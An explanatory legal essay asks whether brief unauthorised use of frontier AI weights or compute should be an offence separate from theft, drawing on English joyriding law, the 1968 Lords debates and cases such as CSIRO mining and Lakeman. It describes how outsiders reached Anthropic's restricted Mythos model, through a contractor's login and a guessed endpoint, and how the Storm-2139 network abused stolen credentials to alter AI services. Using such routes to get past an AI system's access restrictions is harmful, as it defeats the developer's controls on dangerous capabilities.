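# Should unauthorised short-term use of frontier AI weights or compute be a separate offence from theft?

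## What does it mean to use AI weights or compute without permission?

The most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, depend on a trained model and the banks of specialised chips that run it, both of which are expensive. Occasionally someone uses one or the other without permission for a while and then stops. The question is whether the criminal law should make such short-term use a separate offence from theft.

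Under the Theft Act 1968, which applies in England and Wales, a person who dishonestly takes a car, intending never to return it, commits theft. A joyrider, who takes a car without consent and later gives it up, commits a separate offence called taking without consent, for which prosecutors need not prove any intention to keep the car. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an equivalent offence covering AI, so anyone who wants to apply the distinction to AI has to start with fairly basic questions, such as what exactly the intruder has used.

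### Weights, compute and custodians

Current AI models are, in practice, very large files of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by independent experts with advisers from more than 30 countries, defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, a layered web of simple calculating units. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights on one example after another until the outputs improve. The finished weights hold the result of that training, so anyone with a full copy and suitable computers can run the model without further help from the developer.

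Running a model, which specialists call inference, means giving it an input, such as a question or an image, and having a computer use the weights to calculate an output. Usually the input goes over the internet to a data centre, the weights stay there, and only the output comes back. A company can therefore let millions of people run a model without giving any of them a copy.

"Compute" is the field's shorthand for computational resources. Bengio and colleagues use the word broadly to cover chips, software and data centres. The useful sense for criminal law is narrower and means processing time on the specialised chips that train or run AI models. An hour of a chip's time used for one person's job is unavailable to anyone else.

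A cloud provider, contractor or outside tester may hold a developer's weights on the developer's behalf, and is here called a custodian. Microsoft is one example. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit in a federal court in Virginia, describes how OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's infrastructure and how those models now run in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. If an intruder gets into an Azure customer's account and asks an OpenAI model for a picture, the intruder is using the customer's account, Microsoft's chips and OpenAI's model. All three might reasonably feel wronged, and it is not obvious which of them the law should regard as the victim.

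A contractor with a login but no copy of the weights is not a custodian in this sense. However, an outsider who only wants to try the model may find the login just as useful as a copy.

### Three acts that people call theft

Copying weights gives the copier a working model. The owner still has the original and can use it as before, but no longer controls who else has the model.

An intruder who runs a model where it is hosted gets outputs without removing the weights, and the owner can end the intrusion by closing the account or moving the model. The intruder also uses some of the owner's processing time, but if only a few people are chatting to the model, the amount may be trivial compared with the owner's main concern, which is strangers using abilities it had decided to restrict.

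Unauthorised use of compute need not involve anyone else's AI model. A person can train their own hobby model on somebody else's chips, or use the chips to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by running long calculations. The owner loses machine time and pays for the electricity, and other users may have to wait.

People, including prosecutors, often describe unauthorised use of AI weights or compute as stealing. In *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, 2025), the acting US Attorney said, "Cryptojacking is simply high-tech thievery," although the man had pleaded guilty to computer fraud. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York) says the defendant "stole" more than $3.5 million in cloud computing services,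 in a case where the charges included wire fraud. This wording isn't necessarily careless, because in ordinary speech someone who runs up a huge bill on another person's account has stolen something. But a lawyer has to specify what was stolen, which is harder.

Distillation is also often called theft, but it doesn't require the original model's weights. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six AI firms based in China of doing this on a large scale to the main American model families, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Because the developer means to keep the student model, distillation is a poor example of short-term use, and the cases below leave it out.

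### Four cases

| Case | Who acts | What the person does | Main act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee | Runs private jobs on the employer's AI computing cluster | Consuming processing time |
| 2 | Outsiders | Use a restricted model through a contractor's login; the weights never move | Running a model where it sits |
| 3 | An employee | Copies weights to an outside machine, runs them for a weekend and deletes the copy | Copying weights |
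| 4 | An outsider | Uses stolen cloud credentials to run AI jobs at the account holder's expense | Consuming processing time, often by running a hosted model |

In all four cases, the owner still has its weights and machines at the end. The employees in Cases 1 and 3 have permission to use the systems for some purposes, unlike the outsiders in Cases 2 and 4.

### Case 1: private jobs on the employer's cluster

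The closest well-documented prosecution comes from Australia and involved scientific supercomputers with no particular connection to AI. In January 2018 CSIRO, the national science agency, hired Jonathan Khoo as a contractor to work on data archiving and software support, which gave him legitimate access to its servers and supercomputers. According to the Australian Federal Police, in *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), he used that access to modify data without authorisation and mine cryptocurrency for himself. CSIRO noticed that something was seriously impairing its systems and reported it, and by March police were searching his home.

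The mining lasted just over a month. iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* reports from the sentencing hearing that Khoo ran 2,903 command scripts on two high-performance machines and made A$9,422 in Ethereum and Monero. He pleaded guilty to unauthorised modification of data to cause impairment, which carries up to ten years in prison. In September 2020 the court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

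The magistrate, Erin Kennedy, accepted that CSIRO's operations had suffered no permanent impairment, but held that Khoo's mining had slowed the machines and caused a loss of productivity. The Royal Australian Navy and a cardiac research institute were among the other organisations that used the machines, and police said Khoo had diverted capacity from medical research, climate modelling and pulsar data analysis. CSIRO put its loss from reduced capacity, including hardware and software, at A$76,668, about eight times what he earned. The figure doesn't show how many legitimate jobs ran late.

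So a court has treated a month's unauthorised use of a computer as a serious crime, even though everything was still in place afterwards. Case 1 is less conspicuous than Khoo's. He installed mining software and altered data, and the charge he admitted depended on modification and impairment. An employee at an AI company might submit one more training job to a queue they use every day, where it would look much like their colleagues' jobs, perhaps without anyone noticing a slowdown. Training a hobby model over a weekend also doesn't produce a sum of money that a court can read off an account, as mining does, and the employee may honestly think it is like printing a boarding pass at work.

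### Case 2: the Mythos incident

Case 2 closely resembles a real case. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public because of its skill at hacking. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, in testing, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working code to exploit such flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to a dozen launch partners (itself among them) and about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

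A small group of outsiders was using the model the same day. They belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat platform, where people swapped information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, and most of what is known about the group comes from that report.

The group used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, with help from details leaked in a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The Next Web identifies the weakness as the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a supplier.

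The access lasted at least two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 23 April 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access. No public account gives the date the access ended.

Bloomberg's source said that the group used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity work. The group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access but much weaker evidence of what it did during the rest of the fortnight. For that, there is little evidence beyond the word of someone familiar with the matter. Accounts of the motive also differ. The Next Web reports that the group called itself curious, while SiliconANGLE reports that it avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. Both may be true, but people who avoid hacking so that they won't be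 caught are not quite as harmless as "curious" suggests. The source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Techopedia, which also spoke to the company, noted that Anthropic had not said whether anyone had removed data. Nobody has publicly alleged that the group copied the weights, and a login for querying a model does not ordinarily give access to its weights. It is therefore reasonable to assume that nobody copied them, though Anthropic has not said so explicitly.

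No criminal charge has become public in the months since. The episode also does not seem to appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September collection of case studies covering December 2025 to August 2026. Only one of those cases, an instance of illicit distillation, involved a Mythos-class model. Little can be inferred from the omission, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable or new and may have treated the Discord group as a supplier security matter.

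This incident looks more like a joyride than the other real ones do. The group apparently wanted to try something powerful that it was not allowed to have, and there is no report that it sold anything or did any damage. But a joyrider eventually leaves the car, and these users were still using what they had accessed when the press found them. Nothing suggests that they planned to stop before Anthropic shut them out.

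David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if "some random Discord online forum" had got into Mythos, China already had too. He offered no evidence, and the claim seems more like a security professional's reflex than a finding. He was more persuasive in saying that thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had legitimate access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A developer that shares a restricted model that widely has many contractors' logins to secure, and an offence aimed at outsiders would address only part of its problem.

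### Case 3: a weekend with a copy

Case 3 is hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. They do mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. No confirmed weight theft has surfaced in the year since. US agencies' accusations in September 2026 concerned distillation, which uses a model's outputs rather than its weights.

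That finding is limited to confirmed, publicly documented cases, and Case 3 could already have happened several times without appearing in the public record. A company that catches an employee copying a model has good reason to deal with it quietly. An employee who deletes the copy on Sunday night may leave nothing behind except a record of a large file transfer, and perhaps not even that. The lack of examples is therefore a reason to be careful about claims that the problem is common, but only a weak reason to think that it never occurs.

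Suppose an employee works with a model's weights every day and has permission to do so on the company's machines. On Friday evening they copy the weights to a server they have rented privately. Over the weekend they run the model there for their own purposes, perhaps for an experiment that a manager had turned down. They show it to nobody and delete the copy on Sunday, as they had always intended. The company has lost no processing time beyond the moments the transfer took, and it has had its model throughout.

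People are most likely to call this case "theft", because a copy left the company. Yet of the four, this employee also most clearly intends to undo what they did. Deleting the copy would not undo it, though, if someone else had got into the rented server by Saturday.

### Case 4: someone else's account

Microsoft brought the best-known legal action over stolen credentials for hosted AI models. Its Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and in February 2025 the company moved to name four of them, who appear to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the United Kingdom. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the alleged scheme. Members of a network that the company calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources. They used these to get into accounts for AI services, including Azure's, then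 altered what the services would do and resold the access. Some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and the end users made images.

Microsoft alleges in a civil case that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The court granted early orders that let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on, and the company said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. It dropped its claims against one Illinois resident to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed.

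Microsoft relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, and on federal copyright, trade mark and racketeering laws. It also claims interference with contracts and trespass to chattels under Virginia law. Trespass to chattels is a civil wrong that covers meddling with another person's goods, even if they aren't taken permanently, and is the claim in the complaint closest to joyriding. Microsoft does not claim conversion, the civil wrong closest to theft.

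Much of what makes Storm-2139 alarming, such as resale and sexual images, has little to do with brief use and would be objectionable whoever was paying for the account. Three of the defendants are more instructive because Microsoft sued them only for using its service without permission. Microsoft says that the three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained unlawful access, but it does not accuse them of making anything that broke its terms of use.

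The Minnesota prosecution shows the expense to the account holder more clearly. Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, an e-commerce company, in February 2020. Between December 2020 and May 2021, he got into its Amazon cloud account several times and used it to mine Ethereum. This cost the company more than $45,000, and he made a little over $7,000. He falls somewhere between Case 1 and Case 4, since he was an outsider using his former employer's account. No AI was involved. In the much larger New York case, Charles Parks defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He received a year and a day in prison.

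In all three mining cases, the owner lost several times what the offender gained (roughly eight times for Khoo, six for Armbrust and three and a half for Parks). A court that measured the wrong by the offender's gain would therefore arrive at a much smaller figure than one that started from the owner's bill. Neither figure would be easy to calculate for an employee's hobby model or a fortnight of questions to Mythos.

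## Why does English law separate joyriding from theft?

When cars became common, English prosecutors struggled to convict joyriders of theft, so Parliament created a separate offence. Proposals for a similar AI offence draw on that decision, so it helps to know what the joyriding offence requires and how close Parliament later came to abolishing its distinction from theft.

### The two offences side by side

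The Theft Act 1968 contains both joyriding and theft. A person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating another person's property, intending to deprive them of it permanently. Appropriation includes any assumption of the owner's rights, not just carrying something off. The Crown Prosecution Service's charging guidance, *Theft Act Offences*, gives a two-step test for dishonesty. The court establishes what the defendant actually knew or believed, then asks whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct dishonest.

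Under section 12, a person commits an offence by taking a "conveyance" for their own or someone else's use without the owner's consent or other lawful authority. A passenger who knows the car was taken this way also commits the offence.

| | Theft | Taking without consent |
|---|---|---|
| What the offender takes | Almost any property, including money and intangible property | A conveyance built or adapted to carry people by land, water or air |
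| Mental element | Dishonesty, and an intention to deprive the owner permanently | Knowledge that there is no consent or authority |
| Belief that the owner would have consented | The appropriation is not dishonest, so there is no theft | A complete defence |
| Maximum penalty today | Seven years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both | Six months in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |

The word "conveyance" keeps section 12 narrow. Taking a bicycle falls under a separate rule and is punishable only by a fine, and a court has decided that a horse isn't a conveyance, even when it is wearing a halter. The definition also excludes any craft built to be controlled only by someone who isn't aboard.

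Under section 12, which doesn't mention dishonesty, the prosecution must show that the driver knew they had no authority, as Lord Sumption noted in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Taylor* (2016). A driver who honestly believes the owner would have lent them the car if asked is therefore not guilty, and once the defence raises such a belief, the prosecution has to disprove it. According to the LCCSA's *R v Clotworthy* (1981), a brief case note from a London solicitors' association, the Court of Appeal held that an uninsured defendant could still testify that he expected the owner's consent.

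Parliament originally set the maximum penalties at ten years for theft and three for taking a vehicle. They are now seven years for theft and six months for taking a vehicle, so the ratio has risen from roughly three to one to fourteen to one. A magistrates' court now normally deals with taking without consent. But if a jury trying someone for stealing a car is not satisfied that the defendant stole it, section 12 of the Theft Act 1968 allows the jury to convict of taking the car instead, so a prosecutor who misjudges the driver's intentions doesn't have to lose the whole case.

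Prosecutors infer the driver's intention from what happened to the car. Owners recover most cars that are taken, so the Crown Prosecution Service advises charging the lesser offence where the driver seems only to have used the car and abandoned it. Changing the number plates or deliberately setting fire to the car would suggest theft.

### From stolen petrol to a motoring offence

*When day is done* (Oldridge, 1975), a legal column for the road haulage trade, explains the origin of the joyriding offence with the example of a serviceman who misses the last bus back to camp, "borrows" a car from the street and abandons it near the gates. He hasn't stolen the car, because he never intended to keep it. Prosecutors used to charge people like him with stealing the petrol instead.

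Prosecutors could charge joyriders with stealing the petrol, because it was gone for good. But this was a makeshift charge, since it covered only a few pints of fuel and the owner's complaint was that the car had disappeared. A prosecutor would have much the same problem if the only charge available against someone who broke into an AI system were using its electricity. After motorists complained, Parliament made it an offence to take and drive away a motor vehicle without the owner's consent. Viscount Dilhorne, a former Lord Chancellor, later recalled the petrol charges and placed the change around the time of the Road Traffic Act of 1930.

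Young men's joyrides had become a serious public nuisance, so Parliament made joyriding a crime, as an offence separate from larceny, as theft was then called. Lord Gardiner, Lord Chancellor in 1968, thought the criminal law ought to grow this way. On his account, the reason for the new offence was the amount of trouble joyriders were causing, and a gap in the logic of theft would not have been enough.

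### "Permanently" in the House of Lords

The Criminal Law Revision Committee, a body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, spent seven years reviewing the law of theft and related offences before reporting in 1966. Its report covered temporary deprivation in a single paragraph, number 56. Peers repeatedly read from it in a Lords debate on 5 March 1968, so UK Parliament's record of the debate contains most of that paragraph.

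The committee saw a case for punishing temporary deprivation, because the taker gets the use of the property for nothing while the owner goes without, and the property may come back damaged or too late to be useful. But members were "generally" against treating this as theft, and against creating a general offence of temporary deprivation. They thought that someone who means to return the property, however late, is doing something "essentially different from stealing". They also expected that if the law changed, quarrelling neighbours and relatives would threaten each other with prosecution, students who borrowed their flatmates' things would risk a criminal record, and the police would waste time on complaints of no social importance.

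The committee accepted that it might be wrong. According to UK Parliament's record of the second debate, in April, Lord Conesford read out the last sentence of the paragraph, in which the committee said that Parliament might have to create an offence of temporary deprivation after all if such deprivation became common, or if an intention to return the property became too easy a defence. The maximum penalty would have to be high enough for serious cases.

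In the March debate, Dilhorne moved to strike "permanently" from the definition of theft in the government's bill. He argued that people who mean to return what they take behave the same way as people who mean to keep it, and cause the owner the same loss, so a conviction shouldn't depend on proving which the taker intended. He also doubted that anyone but a lawyer used "steal" so narrowly. The change would shorten the law too, since the special offence for vehicles would become unnecessary.

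Viscount Colville of Culross supported him with an example from the night before, when somebody had taken his car with his notes on the Theft Bill inside. He told the House that he didn't much care whether he got the notes back next week or never, because he had wanted them that day. This is a strong argument about loss, because many things are valuable mainly at a particular time, including a booked hour on a computing cluster. The peers voted for Dilhorne's amendment by 19 to 15.

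Two days later the government announced that it would try to put the word back, and in April Lord Stonham, a Home Office minister, moved to restore it. He thought the reformers had to prove that a real mischief existed, and he asked the House to consider whom they would be turning into thieves. His examples were a man who sneaks into his neighbour's garden to borrow a lawnmower, a reader who takes a fourth book from a library that allows three, and a student who wears his room-mate's dinner jacket to a dance. All three intend to return what they took, but they would have faced a maximum sentence of ten years.

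Dilhorne objected that Stonham kept leaving out the word "dishonestly". Someone who believes that the neighbour won't mind is not dishonest, and would commit no offence under either version of the bill. This answers most cases of borrowing a lawnmower, but not the final version of Stonham's examples, in which the borrower knows, or strongly suspects, that the owner would object. Dilhorne had to rely on the good sense of the authorities in those cases. If someone brought a trivial case to court, he said, the court could convict and impose no punishment.

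Both sides cited Canada. Since 1892 its criminal code had treated an intention to deprive the owner "temporarily or absolutely" as enough for theft, and in March Dilhorne had challenged the government to say what harm this had done. Stonham replied in April that it had done none, apparently because it was hardly used. The only reported cases of theft by temporary deprivation he could find involved motor vehicles, and the Canadians had found they needed a separate provision for those anyway. The courts were unsure even about vehicle cases. In 1964 a young man jumped into a police car as a joke and drove it round the block. The trial court convicted him of theft, but a divided appeal court quashed the conviction.

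Stonham called the Canadian rule a dead letter, while Colville suggested that the Canadian police were using their common sense. The evidence doesn't show who was right, and reported cases are a poor guide to what police and prosecutors do from day to day. But Canada's experience counts equally against the fear that family members would take each other to court and the idea that English law lacked a useful rule.

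Lord Parker of Waddington, the Lord Chief Justice, separated two questions that the other speakers had tended to treat as one: whether anyone had shown that a new offence was needed and, if so, why it should be theft. He imagined an au pair who borrows her employer's coat to go to a dance. He thought she might deserve to lose her job, but he was appalled at the idea of the police having to deal with her. Much the same could be said of the employee in Case 1, at least if the private job is small.

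Gardiner said the label mattered because a theft conviction could keep a young person out of the professions and make insurance hard to obtain for life. As an arbitrator, he had once had to rule that a family company's insurers could refuse to pay for a large burglary because one of its directors had a conviction for stealing something at university 25 years earlier. When Gardiner asked the Director of Public Prosecutions, the Director said he had received no complaints that the word "permanently" made the law of theft too narrow. This is decent evidence that the rule didn't frustrate the police, though we can't infer much from it about victims who never went to them.

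The rule could produce strange results, and Colville had collected examples. A shop worker named Cockburn took cash from the till, meaning to replace it with a cheque, and the Court of Appeal held that this was larceny because he wouldn't be putting back the same notes and coins. In a much older case, a man took secret despatches about the Ionian Islands from the Colonial Office and sent them to a newspaper, which published them. The jury acquitted him because it did not think he had intended to deprive the Office of its documents. Publishing the contents caused the damage, but the charge depended on what he meant to do with the paper. A court might face a similar difficulty if someone copied an AI model and kept the copy only for a weekend.

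The government won by 39 votes to 37. When the Theft Act became law that July, "permanently" was in it.

### Exceptions for cars, paintings and electricity

Parliament kept the general rule but made exceptions for particular kinds of property. One exception came from a single case, in which a man took Goya's portrait of the Duke of Wellington from the National Gallery and kept it for four years. During that time he apparently tried to make its return conditional on a large payment to charity. A jury acquitted him of stealing the painting. According to Colville, he could be convicted only of taking the frame.

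Section 11 of the Act therefore makes it an offence to remove, without authority, an article on display in a building that the public can visit. As enacted, the maximum sentence was five years in prison, two more than for taking a car. Conesford thought the provision ridiculous because it would protect a picture in the National Gallery but not one in his own house. Gardiner and Parker thought the jury had got the Goya case wrong. If so, Parliament created an offence to correct one bad verdict, which suggests that it doesn't always wait for a problem to become as widespread as joyriding before legislating.

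Using electricity dishonestly and without authority is also a separate offence, under section 13, and the prosecution does not have to prove an intention to deprive anyone permanently. It is less clear how far this offence applies to borrowed computing power.

Baroness Wootton of Abinger, an experienced magistrate who sided with Dilhorne, warned that Parliament would have to go on creating offences like these for as long as it kept the word "permanently" in the definition of theft. Half a century later, it created another under the Pet Abduction Act. Since August 2024, a person can commit an offence by taking a dog or cat out of someone's lawful control, whether or not they mean to keep it. This doesn't quite match Wootton's prediction, because taking a pet for good was already theft. The Crown Prosecution Service says the new offence recognises that cats and dogs are sentient and suffer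 when someone steals them. Parliament seems willing to add a specific offence when theft describes the harm poorly, as well as when theft doesn't cover it.

### When a joyride ends badly

A maximum of six months can look feeble if the joyrider hits someone. Since 1992, section 12A of the Theft Act 1968 has provided a more serious offence, aggravated vehicle-taking. The prosecution first proves the ordinary offence. It then proves that, before the owner recovered the vehicle, one of four things happened:

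- someone drove it dangerously on a road or in another public place;
- the driving led to an accident that injured someone;
- the driving led to an accident that damaged other property; or
- the vehicle itself suffered damage.

The maximum sentence for the aggravated offence is two years in prison, or fourteen if the accident killed someone (five before the law changed in 2004). The defendant need not have been driving, but can avoid conviction on the aggravated charge by proving that the harm came before their own offence or that they were nowhere near the vehicle when it happened.

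In 2008 Anthony Dibble, an 18-year-old who worked part-time at a garage, took a customer's Range Rover for an outing without permission and crashed it. *Stych v Dibble* (2012), a later High Court case about insurance, records that the crash left one of his friends paralysed. Dibble received 14 months in prison for aggravated vehicle-taking. His position was uncomfortably close to that of a custodian's employee, because the owners had entrusted their car to the business where he worked.

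The offence does not make a joyrider liable for everything that goes wrong afterwards. Jack Taylor got a truck from a friend whose employer owned it, and collided with a scooter on a narrow lane, killing its rider. He was over the drink-drive limit and uninsured, but prosecutors accepted that they couldn't fault his driving. They argued that taking the truck without authority was fault enough. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a fault in the driving must have contributed to the accident. A similar problem would arise in Case 3 if a stranger broke into the rented server on Saturday. A court might find it enough that the copy should never have been there, or it might also consider how carelessly the employee had guarded it.

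### Drivers who already had permission

Cases 1 and 3 involve employees who exceed their permission. Courts have dealt with the equivalent problem for cars and lorries for decades, and their decisions have been somewhat inconsistent.

*Theft and the taking of motor vehicles (2)* (Oldridge, 1972) contrasts two lorry drivers. In *Mowe v Perraton* (1952), a driver made an unauthorised journey in his employer's vehicle during working hours. The court held that he had committed no offence because he already lawfully possessed the vehicle and so could not take it. In *R v Wibberley* (1965), a driver finished work at about five and parked the lorry outside his house, which his employer didn't mind. At seven he drove it on business of his own. The court upheld his conviction because his authority to use the lorry had ended with the working day.

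A borrower can also commit the offence by using a car beyond what the owner allowed. In *R v Phipps and McGill* (1970), a man borrowed a car to take his wife to the station, on condition that he brought it straight back. He kept it overnight and drove it to Hastings the next day. The Court of Appeal held that using the car after the agreed trip was an offence unless he reasonably believed that the owner would have agreed. The case was decided under older motoring legislation, and the wording of the Theft Act 1968 does not require that belief to be reasonable.

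*McKnight v Davies* (1974) came closest to a general test for employees. Lord Widgery, then Lord Chief Justice, accepted that a driver doesn't "take" a lorry every time he makes a short detour during the working day. The driver does take it if he disregards the owner's rights and treats the lorry as his to control, and on this view the time of day is only evidence of whether he has done so.

Courts elsewhere have been stricter. In *Maule v Meama* (1970), decided by the Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea, an employee was supposed to leave his employer's vehicle at Koge overnight. At the turning for Koge, he drove the other way with a woman he was romantically interested in. The judge held that his use became unlawful as soon as he was driving for his own purposes and no longer his employer's. But the judge added that a driver who went slightly out of his way for a drink or some shopping would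 not be acting unlawfully, since he could reasonably assume that his employer wouldn't object.

Unauthorised use is harder to identify for an AI engineer than for any of these drivers. The lorry driver parks at five, so a court can see that the evening trip is a different journey. An engineer's login may work all night, and a private job may run beside a legitimate one on the same machines. *McKnight* would probably be the most helpful case, because a court could ask whether the engineer had treated the cluster as their own. A ten-minute experiment might pass as a detour, but a month of cryptocurrency mining would not. The parties would argue a great deal about everything in between, often over what the employer had tolerated before.

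Someone who tricks an owner into lending a vehicle may not commit the section 12 offence, because consent obtained by fraud may still count as consent. The Crown Prosecution Service therefore advises charging fraud.

### Sitting in a parked car

The joyriding offence also requires the vehicle to move. In *Regina v Bogacki* (1973), three men had tried and failed to start a bus in a garage. The trial judge told the jury that "taking" meant assuming possession for an unauthorised use, however briefly. He said that a couple who found an unlocked car behind a cinema and had sex in it would be guilty.

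The Court of Appeal rejected the argument that "takes" means "uses". Lord Justice Roskill pointed out that section 12 already contains the word "use", so this reading would redundantly define the offence as using a conveyance for one's own use. The prosecution must therefore prove that the defendant took control of the vehicle without authority and that it then moved, even slightly.

Parliament could have chosen different wording. The Papua New Guinea law under which the Koge driver was convicted covered anyone who "drives or uses" a vehicle without consent. The difference would matter a good deal to anyone adapting section 12 for AI. The outsiders in Case 2 never move the weights, so they are more like the couple behind the cinema than a joyrider, and an AI offence that copied the word "takes" might well miss them.

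### Should all temporary taking be theft?

Some academic lawyers had sided with Dilhorne even before the 1968 votes. A group at the University of Kent criticised the bill in *The Times* for retaining "permanently", and pointed out that many other countries did without that requirement. Glanville Williams, a leading criminal law professor who had sat on the committee, wrote in 1961 that someone who took a thing and merely foresaw that the owner might not get it back was not generally guilty of larceny. He wanted any new statute to settle such borderline cases expressly. By 1981 he was arguing in the *Criminal Law Review* that temporary appropriation should be theft.

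The disagreement is partly about what theft law should protect. Lord Wilberforce, one of the senior judges who sat in the Lords, argued in the March debate that requiring an intention to deprive the owner permanently belonged to an age when people stole sheep. The bill's new definition of property included intangible things, and he thought theft should cover the dishonest appropriation of business secrets and other economic benefits. People steal such benefits by enjoying them, so it makes little sense to ask whether the owner will get them back. The argument was about commerce in 1968, but it would also apply well to someone who had used a secret AI model for a fortnight.

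Lord Morris of Borth-y-Gest, another judge, replied with the example of a man who dishonestly takes a car for his own convenience, then returns it to the same place in the same condition. The owner may never know it was gone, and Lord Morris thought nobody would call this stealing. When Viscount St Davids asked whether such a thing had ever happened, Lord Morris more or less conceded that he had made it up to test the principle.

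The example is far-fetched for cars, because driving uses petrol and wears out the tyres, but it is nearly Case 3 when applied to AI weights. Colville's argument from the missing notes does not apply there, since the owner hasn't gone without anything. Anyone who still wants to call it theft has to rely on the taker's free benefit or the owner's loss of control, and the 1968 debate did not focus on either.

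Even Conesford, who voted with Dilhorne both times, accepted that there was an argument for making temporary deprivation a separate offence rather than theft. He thought it was up to the government to make it.

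## Could brief use of weights or compute be theft in England today?

To prove theft in any of the four cases, a prosecutor would have to identify property that the defendant appropriated. Because Parliament kept "permanently" in the definition of theft, they would also have to prove that the defendant meant to deprive the owner of it for good. A charge of stealing weights would probably fail on both points. A charge of stealing compute would have a better chance, although people worry less about compute.

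### The exam questions

In the 1970s a Liverpool student called Moss got hold of an exam paper in advance, read it and returned it. He had never meant to keep the paper, so prosecutors accused him of stealing the university's confidential information, namely the questions. A magistrate dismissed the charge, and in *Oxford v Moss* (1979) the Divisional Court agreed that the questions were not property.

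The judges in that case gave very brief reasons. A fuller explanation came only in the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), where Lord Justice Popplewell equated knowledge with the "pure information" that nobody can steal. Knowledge exists in people's heads, whether or not anyone has written it down, and a person who passes it on still has it.

Only half of this applies to AI weights. Nobody keeps a model's weights in their head, as they might exam questions, and someone who memorised a few thousand of the numbers would know nothing useful. But a developer still has its weights after someone copies them, just as the university still had its questions. *Oxford v Moss* therefore doesn't settle the matter, and the closest modern guidance is *Lakeman*, which is about a video game.

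### Gold pieces and the data behind them

Players of Old School RuneScape, an online role-playing game, earn "gold pieces" by doing tasks or trading with each other. The rules forbid selling gold for real money, but players do it. Prosecutors allege that Andrew Lakeman, who worked for the game's publisher, Jagex, got into 68 players' accounts in 2018, took about 705 billion gold pieces and sold them. Jagex put the gold's trading value at £543,123.

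Before any trial, a Crown Court judge ruled that the gold wasn't property, partly because its supply is endless. The Court of Appeal reversed this in January 2026, pointing out that a manufacturer can go on making identical paper clips indefinitely and each one is still property. The UK Supreme Court's case summary, *R v Lakeman* (2026), dates Lakeman's application for a further appeal to 27 March. The court refused permission later that year, according to the law firm Wiggin's note *From loot to litigation* (2026), so the Court of Appeal's ruling stands.

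The appeal judges first had to decide what the alleged thief had taken. A player sees gold pieces on the screen, but outside the game there is only an entry in the coded data on Jagex's servers. The court considered whether the gold pieces, rather than the data, were property. It called the gold pieces "real functional things distinct from the code which creates them".

The court held that the data is not rivalrous, which means that one person's use of it doesn't prevent anyone else's. Somebody could in theory copy the entry for a million gold pieces onto another computer, but the copy would buy nothing. The gold, by contrast, is rivalrous, because a player who spends it or hands it over no longer has it. The court compared the gold to Bitcoin and quoted the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, as saying that copying a banknote's serial number does not produce a second note. Jagex's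 software carries out a "transfer" by deleting one entry and writing another, but the judges thought this made no difference, because as far as the players are concerned the gold has moved.

### Does this reasoning extend to weights?

The reasoning in *Lakeman* depends on separating the valuable thing, a player's gold, from the data that records it, since a copy of that data is just a useless line of code. This separation is much harder to make for weights, because anyone who copies them has the model and can run it as well as the developer can if they have the chips.

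This could give a prosecutor considerable support for arguing that weights are property. The court set the data aside in *Lakeman* because a copy of it might not represent "anything of value to anyone", which is plainly untrue of weights. The court also read the definition of property in section 4 of the Theft Act 1968 very broadly, to cover anything that people would ordinarily describe as capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason for an exception. People do talk about weights this way, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "model weight theft". The judges added that rivalrousness can be a helpful sign of property in a criminal case but isn't a requirement.

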